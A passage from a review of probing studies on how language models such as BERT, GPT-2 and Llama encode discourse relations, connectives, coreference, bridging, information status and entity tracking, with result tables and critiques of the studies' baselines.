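Negation often accompanies contrast, and tense can be just as informative. In "The shop closed. Its owner had died.", "had died" places the death before the closure, which makes the death a likely reason for the closure. Span length also helps, at least in RST, where a very short span such as "he said" usually gives the source of the information in the other span.

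A connective can also be present without marking the relation in question. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs*, discuss a pair of sentences about the stock market. The first begins with "Instead" and describes a rally that paused and then resumed. The second is about the market closing shortly after its high for the day. The correct label is temporal, but a model they trained chose comparison. They suspect that "Instead" misled it, although that word links the first sentence to something earlier. The model also chose comparison for a causal pair in which both sentences contain "think about", and they suspect that the repetition misled it.

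Explicit examples still differ from ordinary implicit ones after their connectives are deleted, because writers don't leave connectives out at random. In 2013, Gary Patterson and Andrew Kehler trained a classifier that successfully predicted whether a pair of text spans had a connective, using shallow linguistic features. *DisSent* (2017) sets a harder version of this task by giving the classifier only a vector for each sentence. Probing studies should therefore report separate scores for explicit and implicit examples, even after deleting the connectives.

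### Probes tested on implicit relations

Chen and colleagues' DiscoEval collection does report separate scores. For explicit relations, Chen and colleagues took pairs of consecutive sentences from the Penn Discourse Treebank and deleted the connective. For implicit relations, no connective was there to delete. They turned each sentence into a vector with a frozen encoder and gave a linear probe

[x₁, x₂, x₁ ⊙ x₂, |x₁ − x₂|]

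Here x₁ and x₂ are the two sentence vectors, ⊙ multiplies them element by element, and the last term contains the absolute values of their differences. The probe classified explicit pairs into 12 relations and implicit pairs into 11. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Skip-thought, trained to predict neighbouring sentences, and DisSent, trained to predict connectives, are older recurrent encoders.

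| Encoder | Explicit, connective deleted | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-thought | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| DisSent | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| ELMo | 41.3 | 41.8 |
| BERT, smaller version | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| BERT, larger version | 44.3 | 43.6 |

Without the connective, explicit relations are about as hard to identify as implicit ones. On implicit relations, the larger version of BERT scores only 3.4 points higher than Skip-thought, and the results include neither a surface baseline nor the score for always choosing the most common relation. However, DiscoEval puts BERT at a disadvantage by encoding each sentence separately, so the test can't detect relations that a model computes only when it processes both sentences together.

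In *How Does Pretraining Improve Discourse-Aware Translation?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the models both text spans of a relation together. They froze BERT, BART and GPT-2 and trained a two-layer probe on each of the 12 layers in each model, using 19 labels from the Penn Discourse Treebank. BART did best, but no layer of any model reached 60% accuracy on the full dataset. BERT and BART both peaked at the ninth layer. GPT-2 was best at its first layer and got steadily worse in later ones, which suggests that its probe depended on word identity.

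In all three models, accuracy was much lower on implicit relations than on explicit ones. It was about as low for relations signalled by some other expression, such as "this metaphorical connection made", which annotators mark as a separate type. So a phrase that makes the relation clear to a reader did not help the probe much unless it was a standard connective. These other expressions vary widely and examples are few, so the probe had little chance to learn them.

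Huang and colleagues also tested where BART stores information about the discourse relation in explicit examples. They ran the whole text through the model, then probed either the connective's vectors or the vectors of the two arguments without the connective. The connective's vectors gave higher accuracy in every layer through the tenth, but the arguments' vectors gave higher accuracy in the eleventh. In BART's decoder, accuracy rose for the arguments and fell for the connective.

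BART had the connective in its input when it computed the arguments' vectors, so self-attention could copy the connective's identity into the vectors of neighbouring words. Such copying would produce the rise in one curve and the fall in the other. The results therefore don't show that the arguments' vectors describe the relation independently of the connective. To rule out copying, the researchers would have had to delete the connective before running the model.

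The same study compares probing scores with performance on Chinese-to-English translation. Huang and colleagues built translation systems from the three models and updated only one of the original layers at a time. Of the four layers they tried, the one with the best probing score also gave the best translations by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. This was the first layer for GPT-2 and the ninth for BART, where the ninth layer had a BLEU of 6.03 and the first had 5.27. The agreement is hard to attribute to discourse knowledge, because BLEU mostly reflects word choice and a layer can be useful for translation for many other reasons. The scores are also very low for a translation system.

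In *Probing Multilingual Language Models for Discourse*, Kurfalı and Östling (2021) fine-tuned the models on English implicit relations before testing them on TED talks in seven languages. The scores therefore do not describe the original vectors, so they do not extend these results to other languages.

Fine-tuned systems give an idea of how difficult implicit relations are. The best system in Wang and Wu's comparison is their own, which combines RoBERTa with a component that learns to write explanations. It labeled 73.1% of implicit relations correctly when choosing among only the four broad classes of the Penn Discourse Treebank, and 71.8% without the explanations. A fine-tuned version of Llama with 8 billion parameters reached 70.4%, and an earlier ChatGPT model, prompted with a few examples, reached 50.2%. If a system trained for this task gets more than a quarter of cases wrong with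 four options, a linear probe with eleven options could score in the low forties even on good vectors.

### Attention patterns in 13 languages

The largest probing study of discourse relations, *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, uses much newer models. Eichin, Liu and colleagues tested 23 decoders with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Aya. The data came from DISRPT, a benchmark with 224,281 annotated relations in 13 languages. Its corpora follow four annotation schemes with different labels, so the researchers first mapped these labels to a shared set of 17. For example, they merged RST's "restatement" and the Penn Discourse Treebank's "equivalence" into "reformulation".

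Their probe receives attention weights instead of embeddings. Let X(i, j, k, l) be the weight between tokens k and l in head j of layer i, and let S₁ and S₂ be the two spans. For every head, the researchers kept three numbers:

C(i, j) = max of X(i, j, k, l) for k in S₁ and l in S₂

D₁(i, j) = max of X(i, j, k, l) for k and l both in S₁

D₂(i, j) = max of X(i, j, k, l) for k and l both in S₂

C is the strongest connection between the spans, and D₁ and D₂ are the strongest connections within each span. A model with L layers and H heads per layer yields 3LH numbers, or 3,072 for the Llama model with 32 layers of 32 heads. A small network with 512 hidden units predicts the relation from these numbers. The language model processes the whole document, up to a limit of about 4,000 tokens, so the attention weights can also reflect text outside the two spans.

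The best probe, on Aya-23 with 35 billion parameters, averaged 58.2% across the datasets. For comparison, the researchers trained DisCoDisCo, an earlier competition winner, on all the data at once. It averaged 47.9%, although it fine-tunes its encoder. Even a probe on Llama with 3 billion parameters did slightly better, at 49.1%.

However, this comparison makes the probes look better than they are. When Eichin and colleagues trained a separate DisCoDisCo model for each dataset, the average rose to 65.7%, which is 7.5 points above the best probe. The 47.9% figure evidently reflects how poorly one fairly small encoder handles 13 languages and many annotation practices, and does not measure what people or good systems can achieve on this benchmark.

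Larger models mostly did better within a family, but their training languages mattered too. Aya-23 beat the largest Llama and Qwen models despite having about half as many parameters. Phi-4, trained mainly on English, reached 51.6%, compared with 54.5% for a Qwen model of the same size. The BLOOM models, although trained on 46 languages, scored between 38 and 44%.

Eichin and colleagues then tested how well Aya's probe transfers between languages. After training on English alone, it correctly labelled 49% of the Spanish relations, 48.2% of the Portuguese and 45.3% of the French. For almost every language, training the probe on all the languages matched or beat training it on that language alone, with gains of 6.9 points for Turkish and 2 points each for Farsi and Chinese. DisCoDisCo showed the opposite pattern. The probe did better with single-language training only for Thai, by 3.2 points.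 The Thai corpus contains only explicit relations, so a connective is always present.

The probe's transfer to Spanish shows that it didn't learn only English connectives. It may still rely on connectives, since a multilingual model may process "because" and "porque" in much the same way, and a head that responds to such words would then produce similar weights in both languages. The probe could also rely on cues such as span length, which don't depend on vocabulary.

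When Eichin and colleagues probed Aya's layers one at a time, accuracy rose quickly at first and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. It dropped in later layers, by almost 50% for Turkish and Thai, but recovered somewhat in the last layer for these two languages and Chinese. They suggest that the middle layers represent discourse in a form shared across languages, and that layers near the output are more specific to each language. This agrees with the peak at layer nine in BERT and BART, as far as one can compare attention weights in a large decoder with embeddings in small models.

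The probe did best on adversative relations, such as contrast and concession, and on enablement, which includes purpose. It did worst on explanation and evaluation. It often confused elaboration, the most frequent label, with explanation and with framing, which supplies background. The researchers conclude that models struggle where a relation requires implicit reasoning. Connectives could also account for some of the difference, because "but" and "in order to" clearly mark contrast and purpose, whereas no common connective marks an evaluation. The labels also cause some errors. The probe labelled most comparisons as adversative, and some of the original corpora do not separate similarities from differences.

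How much of the 58.2% reflects discourse knowledge is hard to determine. The benchmark mixes explicit and implicit relations, and the paper has no separate scores for them. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes a surface baseline, a control task or an untrained network. The appendix does vary what the probe receives, and one of these results is revealing. With Phi-4, the weights inside the two spans gave 41.3% accuracy on their own, compared with 46.9% for the weights between the spans and 51.9% for everything. The probe could therefore get most of its score without any direct measure of how the spans connect. (The weights inside the second span are not wholly independent of the first, since earlier layers have already mixed the two.)

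The pooling formula may also make C depend on span length. Two spans of five tokens have 25 weights between them, while two spans of 30 tokens have 900, and the largest of 900 numbers tends to be higher than the largest of 25. Length could also have the opposite effect, because each token in a long text spreads its attention over more words. Averaging the weights instead of taking the maximum lowered accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter Llama only from 50.8% to 48.7%, but this doesn't rule out an effect of length, because averages also fall as texts get longer. A predictor given just the lengths of the two spans and the distance between them would be an informative and easily computed baseline.

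Finally, attention weights differ from embeddings. A weight measures how much one token contributes to another's vector, but not what it contributes. Because the weights are computed from the embeddings, any relation they reveal must be at least partly encoded in the embeddings. A probe on the embeddings could still score higher or lower, and might peak at different layers.

### Filling in the connective

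Another approach is to hide the connective and have the model predict it. Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021), in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, did this with eight encoders: two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, and four of ALBERT. These models learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, so the test needs no probe or labelled training examples.

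The first test used 17,476 passages with a single-word connective from the Penn Discourse Treebank. A model was correct if it gave the original connective a higher probability than any of the other 65 candidates. The larger RoBERTa was correct in 66% of cases and the smaller BERT in 47%, both far above chance. People would not score 100% either, because several connectives often fit.

Accuracy differed greatly between relations. The larger RoBERTa predicted 79% of the connectives that add a further point, such as "and" or "also", but only 51% of those that mark concession and 34% of those that mark results, such as "so". The smaller BERT predicted 73%, 18% and 20%, respectively. Both models often chose "and" by mistake. That word fits almost anywhere, so a model can do well in ordinary text by choosing it whenever no other connective seems clearly better.

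Pandia and colleagues therefore turned to items from psycholinguistic experiments, which come in two versions that share the usual cues. In one example, Mr. Brown is planning to look for new glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. The next sentence starts with a blank, which should be filled with "so" or "therefore" if he now heads towards the optician and with "however" if he heads towards the shoe store. The two versions have the same grammar and nearly the same words, and both "glasses" and "shoes" appear earlier. To choose correctly, a model has to compare what he does with what his priorities suggest he would do.

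There were 30 such pairs, and a model solved a pair only if it preferred the right kind of connective in both versions. The next test concerned the word "and". "Maggie did the paperwork by hand and the company bought new computers" suggests that the paperwork came first, although "and" does not literally mean "and then". This is an implicature, so a speaker can confirm it or take it back. The researchers added either "which is to say" or "in fact" to the sentence, then repeated the sentence with a blank in place of "and". The model should prefer "before" to "after" in the blank if the added phrase was "which is to say", and the reverse if it was "in fact". They made 160 such pairs.

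The last test checked whether models, like people, tend to mention events in the order in which they happened. In "___ the campaign finance laws changed, Albert ran for mayor of his city", "after" gives this order. When the clause about Albert comes first and the blank follows it, "before" does. The table gives the results as percentages. In the last three columns, the model had to choose the expected word in both versions of a pair, which two independent random choices would do 25% of the time.

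| Model (parameters in millions) | Connectives in news text | Glasses and shoes | "And then" implicature | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110) | 47 | 0 | 8 | 38 |
| BERT (340) | 51 | 3 | 4 | 39 |
| RoBERTa (125) | 61 | 0 | 18 | 24 |
| RoBERTa (355) | 66 | 10 | 4 | 26 |
| ALBERT (11) | 42 | 0 | 2 | 41 |
| ALBERT (17) | 48 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| ALBERT (58) | 56 | 7 | 4 | 31 |
| ALBERT (223) | 57 | 30 | 6 | 26 |

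On the glasses and shoes examples, the models nearly always made the same kind of choice in both versions. The smaller BERT was right on 73% of the concessive versions and 27% of the causal ones, but it never got both versions of a pair right, so it gave the same answer to both every time. Accuracy on either version alone would have been misleading.

The largest ALBERT did better than its 30% suggests. Pandia and colleagues describe this score as narrowly above chance, but 25% is not the natural comparison, because a model that ignores the difference between the versions would rarely change its answer. The percentages imply that this model changed its answer in ten of the 30 pairs, correctly in nine and the wrong way round in one. A model with no sensitivity to the context would get at least nine of ten changes right about 1% of the time. This is some evidence of sensitivity, though it comes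 from the best of eight models and very few items.

The same reasoning makes the implicature results look less uniform. The ALBERT model with 17 million parameters solved 20% of the pairs and never got both versions wrong, so it responded to the two phrases in the expected direction. The larger RoBERTa solved 4% and got both versions wrong in 22%, so its responses went mostly in the opposite direction. However, every pair uses the same two phrases, so an association between "in fact" and "after" could produce ALBERT's result. The test's sentences are also rather awkward, and Pandia and colleagues relied on linguistic theory for the expected answers without testing people.

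In a follow-up, the researchers compared sentences containing "and" with otherwise identical ones containing "and then". Adding "then" makes "after" contradictory in the version with "in fact" and "before" redundant in the version with "which is to say", so both words should become less probable. The models gave them a higher probability in the sentence with plain "and" no more than 3% of the time, except for the larger RoBERTa, which did so in 21% of the redundant cases. Chance is 50%, so these scores indicate that "then" consistently raised the words' probability. A likely reason is that one word about time makes another more probable.

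To express the order of events, all eight models preferred "after" at the start of the sentence in 68 to 95% of cases, which looks like the human preference. In the middle, they chose "before" in only 24 to 56% of cases. "After" may simply be more common than "before" at the start of a sentence.

Pandia and colleagues trained nothing, so a correct answer cannot come from a probe that learned the task. But their method limits what they can conclude about embeddings. The model predicts the connective from a single vector, the top layer's vector for the blank, using an output layer trained to predict words. A middle layer or another token might contain information about the relation that does not affect the choice between "so" and "however". Their results show that these models did not use the context to choose the right connective, but a probe on the same 60 passages could still succeed. A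 correct prediction also does not show which parts of a model produced it. Miao and Kan address this problem in *Discursive Circuits* (2025) by swapping connectives.

*Let's be explicit about that* applies word prediction to implicit relations. It inserts each candidate connective between two sentences, has a language model score the resulting texts, and passes them to a classifier for explicit relations. The relation can come from the best-scoring connective c or from all of them together:

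p(relation) = Σ_c p(c) × p(relation | c)

The sum is useful when a model divides its probability between "because" and "since", as both count towards a cause. The paper proposes this as a way to evaluate language models, although the score also depends on the classifier.

Restoring connectives remains difficult for much larger models. In *DiscoTrack*, Bu, Levine and Zeldes (2025) prompted GPT-5, since replaced by newer models, to supply the connective that annotators had inserted between two spans, or to answer that none fits. Its accuracy, averaged over seven languages, was 11.7% without examples and 23.3% with a few. Two people did better on a sample of 30 English items, but this was also their worst task in the benchmark. Part of the difficulty is that several answers are reasonable.

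Bu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to choose among 17 relations in 12 languages, and it was right 48% of the time without examples. Its most common error, made 222 times, was labeling a cause as an explanation. In their scheme, "Kim fell because Mary pushed her" is a cause, while "this hat will fit because I've had the same one before" is an explanation. Both involve "because", so GPT-5 had often identified one span as a reason for the other and missed only a finer distinction, which means the low score is partly due to unfamiliarity with the labels.

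### Connectives between invented words

Brubaker and colleagues reversed the problem by giving the model the connective and asking what follows from it. They used invented words so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge of the things described. A reader can conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables from either "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" or "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes". If "love" and "hate" are swapped, both sentences imply that wugs are not leafy vegetables. The researchers ran the test's 8,880 prompts on 17 models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

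Of the 17 models, 13 were at least five points above chance on causal connectives, but every model was at chance on concessive ones such as "although". A Qwen model trained to reason in writing before it answers did best on the other relations, with 82% on "for example" and similar phrases and over 75% on causes. How often a connective occurs in a large web corpus did not explain the differences. Accuracy rose, especially in larger models, when the sentences used real words, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale", but it rose least for concession.

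For the questions about time, Brubaker and colleagues calculated a surface baseline that always names the first event mentioned. It is right for 92.5% of sentences with connectives like "before" and "afterwards", since most of these sentences mention the events in the order they happened. It is right for only 56.4% of sentences with connectives like "after" and "once", which can also start a sentence. A high score on the first group is therefore no evidence that a model understands the connective.

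On the questions about preferences, a model could follow a similar rule, answering "yes" after "love" and "no" after "hate". It would then be right about every causal sentence of the kind quoted above and wrong about every concessive one. That could be why models often fell below chance when "although" or "even though" came first. If so, their better scores on "because" would not show that they understood that word either, because the rule does not depend on the connective.

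## Entities in a text: coreference, bridging and information status

Sentences are also connected because they refer repeatedly to the same people and things. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, give the example of a recipe that tells the cook to mix eggs, sugar and flour in a bowl "to form a light batter" and then to check "the final batter" for lumps. The two batter phrases corefer, meaning they refer to the same entity. They differ in information status because the first introduces the batter and the second refers back to it. A reader also has to follow what happens to each entity, which is called entity tracking. After the mixing step, for example, the eggs are in the bowl and mixed with the flour.

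Bridging links a phrase to a different entity that helps readers interpret it. If the recipe then mentioned "the rim", readers would take this to mean the rim of the bowl, just as they link "the door" to "the house" in the example from Zeldes and colleagues. The rim and the bowl are separate entities, so the phrases do not corefer.

A classifier can often get all of these right from surface cues:

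| Property | Example | Cues that mimic it |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | "Anna … she" | Repeated words, matching gender and number, recency |
| Bridging | "the house … the door" | Words that often occur together, "the" at a first mention |
| Information status | "a dog … the dog" | "a" or "the", pronoun or noun, repeated words |
| Entity tracking | "The key was in the chest. Anna took it." | The last person or place mentioned with the entity, or its first description if little changes |

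Each cue fails in some cases. In a paragraph about two women, for instance, gender and number cannot determine which of them "she" refers to. Such cases are the most useful for testing embeddings.

### Pronouns and their antecedents

Coreference results from BERT are hard to interpret because a probe with a hidden layer also scores well above chance on a copy of BERT with random weights. In *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020) tried to separate grammar from reference. They expected language models to capture that a pronoun agrees in gender and number with its antecedent (the earlier phrase it refers back to), but not that the two refer to the same entity.

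The researchers probed two left-to-right language models trained on the same text: a recurrent network with 126 million parameters and Transformer-XL, a decoder with 151 million. For each pronoun in the OntoNotes corpus with an antecedent among the previous 60 tokens, the probe had to pick a token from any earlier mention of the same entity. It passed each token's top-layer vector through one hidden layer and chose the earlier token whose output had the largest dot product with the pronoun's. They trained the probe on 4,949 pronouns and tested it on 45,665.

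| Method | Correct antecedents (%) |
|---|---|
| Rule: choose the previous annotated entity | 56.1 |
| Rule: choose an earlier occurrence of the same pronoun | 61.3 |
| Most similar vector, recurrent network | 41.7 |
| Most similar vector, Transformer-XL | 48.5 |
| Probe, recurrent network | 64.8 |
| Probe, Transformer-XL | 75.9 |

The probe on Transformer-XL beats the better rule by 14.6 points, but each rule uses only one or two cues. Sorodoc and colleagues did not include a rule that chose the nearest noun or pronoun of the right gender and number, which would be a harder baseline. The probe did rely on agreement. When it linked a singular pronoun to a noun phrase, that phrase was singular 98.7% of the time.

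The researchers therefore looked at passages that contained pronouns for other entities. With Transformer-XL, the probe's accuracy was 81.8% without such competitors and 73.8% with them. It fell to 48.6% when a competitor had the same gender and to 49.1% when it was the same pronoun. Picking one of the passage's pronouns at random would have been right only 15.7% and 20.3% of the time in these cases, so the probe had some further information. Part of that may have been recency, which the random choice ignores.

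A second probe controlled for recency. It compared two pronouns from anywhere in a document by applying a learned linear transformation to both vectors and measuring the cosine similarity of the results. Among pairs of identical pronouns, such as two occurrences of "she", those that referred to the same entity were more similar on average than those that did not, at any given distance. Word form, gender, number and distance cannot explain this difference. Topic might explain some of it, since two sentences about the same woman are more likely to concern the same events.

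Similarity also fell quickly with distance. Distant mentions of the same entity were less similar on average than nearby mentions of different entities, so the probe could not group pronouns by entity across a whole document. Sorodoc and colleagues concluded that the models had learned something about reference, but had learned grammatical constraints much better. The first probe had the most trouble with "it", which can refer to an event instead of a thing. The antecedent was a verb in about 18% of its errors, compared with less than 2% of its correct answers.

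### Bridging

Agreement in number and gender helps little with bridging, because a door and a house do not have to match in either. The main surface cue is the association between the two words. Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, studied bridging in ISNotes, 50 *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators marked 663 bridging phrases.

Pandit and Hou first measured how much attention each of BERT's 144 heads directs from a bridging phrase to its antecedent and back. Heads in the higher layers directed the most, and a handful did so consistently. These heads attended strongly to closely associated pairs such as "house" and "basement", but weakly to pairs whose connection depends on the particular article, such as "a consultant" and the company Delmed. When they used the consistent heads to choose the antecedent from about 22 candidates,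 they were right for 20.2% of phrases, compared with about 5% for a random choice. The 20.2% is probably a little too high, because they had picked the heads using the same articles.

Their other method uses BERT's word predictions. They inserted "of" and a mask after the bridging phrase's main word, as in "seventeen percent of [MASK]", and chose the candidate BERT gave the highest probability. With the same 22 candidates, this was right 31.6% of the time. They then made the task harder by allowing every earlier phrase in the article as a candidate, 148 on average, and varied how much of the text BERT received. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

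| Text given to BERT | With "of" | Without "of" | With "of", other words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridging phrase alone | 17.2 | 5.6 | – |
| Its sentence | 22.8 | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| Its sentence and the antecedent's | 27.8 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Its sentence, the two before it and the article's first | 26.4 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

Given only the bridging phrase, BERT has no information about what the article describes, yet it reaches 62% of the best score. It only needs to have learned, for example, that a chairman is usually the chairman of a company. This row is therefore a surface baseline for word association, and adding context raises the score by at most 10.6 points.

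Even that gain may not come from understanding the context. A cohesion test by He and colleagues showed that masked models give a word a much higher probability if it has just occurred. Bridging antecedents tend to be close by, so favouring any candidate in the supplied sentences would raise the score. When the antecedent was outside those sentences, BERT was right only 11% of the time.

Pandit and Hou took the drop in scores after shuffling as a sign that meaningful context matters. But the shuffled versions scored lower than the bridging phrase alone, so the scrambled words must have disrupted BERT's predictions. The drop therefore does not show how much BERT gained from the sentences' meaning. The low scores without "of" are also unsurprising because "consultant company" is not a normal way to say "consultant of a company".

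The larger RoBERTa, the best model in the study, found the antecedents of 28.1% of all 663 phrases. A system trained for the task found 50.1%, and an older one with hand-designed features found 36.4%. Overall, the results are good evidence that these models have learned which things go together, such as doors and houses, but weak evidence that they can identify which house in a text a particular door belongs to.

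### New and already mentioned entities

Loáiciga, Beyer and Schlangen (2022), in *New or Old?*, studied information status using a frozen model and a range of baselines. In one of their texts, "a plant gene" appears in one sentence and "the gene" in the next. The probe has to label the first phrase as new and the second as old, meaning already mentioned.

They took vectors from the top layer of Transformer-XL, which had processed each document as a whole. One probe received only the summed vectors of the phrase. Another could also use the vectors of all preceding words, through a learned attention step. The researchers trained the same probes on fastText vectors and included a simple rule that labels pronouns and phrases with "the" as old. They tested everything on phrases' main words alone ("gene") and on whole phrases ("a plant gene"), with these accuracies in per cent:

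| Predictor | Main word | Whole phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Always "new" | 58 | 60 |
| Rule based on pronouns and "the" | 65 | 71 |
| fastText, phrase only | 73 | 78 |
| fastText, phrase and preceding words | 76 | 82 |
| Transformer-XL, phrase only | 87 | 85 |
| Transformer-XL, phrase and preceding words | 87 | 87 |

The contextual embeddings' 22-point lead over the rule on main words overstates what they add, because a main word comes without its article, so neither the rule nor a static vector can use "the". Given the whole phrase and the preceding words, the fastText probe can use the article and the noun, and may be able to detect that the noun has occurred before. It reaches 82%, five points below Transformer-XL.

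Even so, a single contextual vector for a word like "gene" is enough for 87%, while a static vector for the same word gives only 73%, so the contextual vector must contain information about the article or the earlier text. Some of that information may only reflect that the noun is repeated, which could also explain the gain in the invented noun-phrase example. A baseline with a yes-or-no feature for repeated nouns would test this, but Loáiciga and colleagues did not include one. On a subset of shorter documents, GPT-2's vectors gave almost the same results as Transformer-XL's.

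In a second task, the probe had to find the phrases as well as label them. It went through one sentence at a time and marked each token as part of a new entity, part of an old one, or neither. Its best average F1 was 0.78 for main words and 0.66 for whole phrases, compared with 0.67 on whole phrases for the rule based on pronouns and "the". Most of the errors the probe made beyond those of the rule were phrases that the annotators had not marked as entities. Loáiciga and colleagues concluded that the model represents an entity's status but may not be able to identify entities by itself. However, finding the exact boundaries of a phrase is largely a matter of grammar, so the low score on whole phrases is little evidence about discourse knowledge.

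### Why fine-tuning is weaker evidence

Hou (2020), in *Fine-grained Information Status Classification Using Discourse Context-Aware BERT*, trained a classifier to sort the 10,980 phrases in ISNotes into eight categories: old, new, and six kinds of "mediated" entity, which the text has not mentioned but the reader can identify. Bridging phrases are one of these six kinds. With the larger BERT, the classifier labeled 83.7% of phrases correctly, compared with 78.9% for the best earlier system.

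Hou fine-tuned BERT instead of freezing it, so BERT itself may have learned the categories from the roughly 9,900 labelled phrases in each training set. Hou's result shows that BERT is a good starting point for learning information status, and leaves open how much of it the original embeddings contained. Fine-tuning the same network from random weights would give a useful comparison. (Hou's main aim was a better classifier, which does not require one.)

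The classifier also received some discourse information directly. Its input had two markers that indicated whether the same phrase, or one with the same main word, had occurred earlier. Removing parts of the input gave the following accuracies:

| Input to BERT | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Phrase, its sentence and the repetition markers | 83.7 |
| Without the sentence | 82.3 |
| Without the repetition markers | 81.1 |
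| Phrase alone | 77.4 |
| Without the phrase | 58.5 |

The classifier reaches 77.4% accuracy from the phrase alone, and context adds 6.3 points. Much of the labelling therefore depends on wording such as "their father" or "further attacks". When Hou replaced the markers with all the preceding sentences, accuracy fell, so the classifier did not make good use of the full text. Some of its highest attention weights were on "a" and "an" for new entities, and on pronouns such as "it" and "she" for old ones. A probing study has to rule out these surface cues.

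### Nouns that introduce nothing

The phrase "a dog" usually introduces a dog that later sentences can refer to. It doesn't in "Arthur doesn't own a dog", so "It follows him everywhere" would be an odd continuation. A rule based on "a", or on whether "dog" has occurred before, can't distinguish the two kinds of sentence. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 can.

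Besides negation, they tested three other contrasts: "baked a cake" and "wants to bake a cake", "managed to" and "failed to", and "I know that" and "I doubt that". In the first experiment, they measured the probability of a continuation about the cake relative to a neutral one, "it's not a big deal". This relative probability should be higher if there is a cake. It was higher for almost all items in three of the four contrasts, but the models were at chance on "know" and "doubt". The models' success on the other three could come from a simple association, since a negated sentence may often precede an "it" that refers to nothing in particular.

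The second experiment removed this cue by putting both kinds of noun in one sentence:

- Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat.

The next sentence can begin "The shirt is blue" but not "The hat is blue". Each noun has appeared once, with "a", and the first sentence contains a negation whichever continuation follows. The researchers also swapped the nouns and the order of the clauses, which gave four versions of each sentence, so a model that simply preferred a particular noun or the most recent one would be wrong on half of them.

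People chose the expected continuation almost every time. Most of the models were above chance on most contrasts, and GPT-3 on all of them, but no model came close to people. Accuracy was much lower when a model had to be right on all four versions. In 52.3% of cases, the smallest GPT-2 preferred the same noun in all four versions, regardless of what the sentence said about the shirt and the hat. GPT-3 did this in only 7% of cases.

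Schuster and Linzen also had the two largest models continue the sentences freely. More than 20% of the expressions they analysed referred back to something that did not exist, as when GPT-3 wrote about a bag that Chris had failed to knit. References to things that did exist were about twice as common, at 43.8% for the largest GPT-2 and 52.3% for GPT-3.

These results concern the models' output, so a probe might find more in the embeddings. The models are also old now. The follow-up *LIEDER* (2024) found that language models also lack a related principle, novelty, by which a phrase like "a dog" should introduce a dog that the text has not mentioned yet.

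### Decoding and editing a described world

A text can change an entity's state without describing the new state. If a chest contains only a key and someone takes the key, the chest is then empty. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover such unstated facts from BART and T5.

In one of their two datasets, Alchemy, each text lists the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The researchers trained the models further to predict the next instruction in such texts, then froze them. The probe had to predict a beaker's final contents from the encoder's vectors for the words that initially described that beaker. These vectors can reflect later instructions because the encoder reads the context on both sides of each word. The other dataset,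 TextWorld, consists of text adventure games with rooms, doors and containers.

The table gives the percentage of entities for which the probe got every fact right.

| Vectors or rule | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| T5 without the additional training | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Additional training only, no pretraining | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 |
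| Rule: nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Rule: most frequent final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

Most of the information came from ordinary pretraining, since T5 did nearly as well without any training on these datasets. In Alchemy, information about a beaker's state was mainly in the vectors from that beaker's own description. Predictions from the vectors of a different beaker's description were barely better than guessing the most frequent state.

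The researchers then edited the vectors. They encoded two texts with the same opening, followed by draining the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. In the first text, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. No real text had produced this combination, but if the vectors represent the beakers' states, both beakers should now count as empty, and the decoder's next instruction should avoid using either. The edit made such instructions more common with both models, which shows that the decoder uses the information in these vectors. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions were consistent with two empty beakers after the edit, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. With BART, the figure rose from 20.4% and 16.1% to 57.7%.

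A probe can appear to decode an entity's state when it has only detected the last relevant word. If the text says "drain the fourth beaker", the word "drain" is enough to predict that the beaker is empty, whatever was in it before. Kim and Schuster checked how often such shortcuts work in Alchemy. In 62.7% of cases the beaker's final contents were the same as at the start, and in another 24.9% it had been emptied. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the first description with later instructions. The probe was right in 86.8% of the first two groups and 3.1% of the remaining cases.

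This greatly weakens the probing result. The editing result still holds, but it too involves only drained beakers. It shows that the models mark a beaker as emptied and use that mark when generating text, but not that they can work out what a beaker contains after several steps.

### Boxes without shortcuts

Kim and Schuster designed a task to exclude these shortcuts. Seven boxes hold up to three objects each, drawn from 100 everyday nouns, and up to 12 instructions put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". No instruction simply empties a box, so no single word reveals its contents. The objects and boxes are also arbitrary, so knowing where things are usually kept doesn't help.

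The researchers reported results separately for boxes whose contents had changed. They compared the models with a baseline that names up to three random objects from the clauses that mention the box, which is harder to beat than choosing from all objects. The Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the initial description, so they looked accurate on unchanged boxes but failed on changed ones. Of the models in the main comparison, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline on changed boxes, and it still gave the complete contents in more than 25% of cases after seven changes to the same box. In another test, the two worked examples in the prompt shared almost no words with the test text, to prevent the model from copying their wording.

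GPT-3.5 had also been trained on program code, and Kim and Schuster suggested that training on text alone might not be enough for a model to learn entity tracking. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) supported this by testing several families of open models on the same task. The smallest successful models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and extensive additional training on code.

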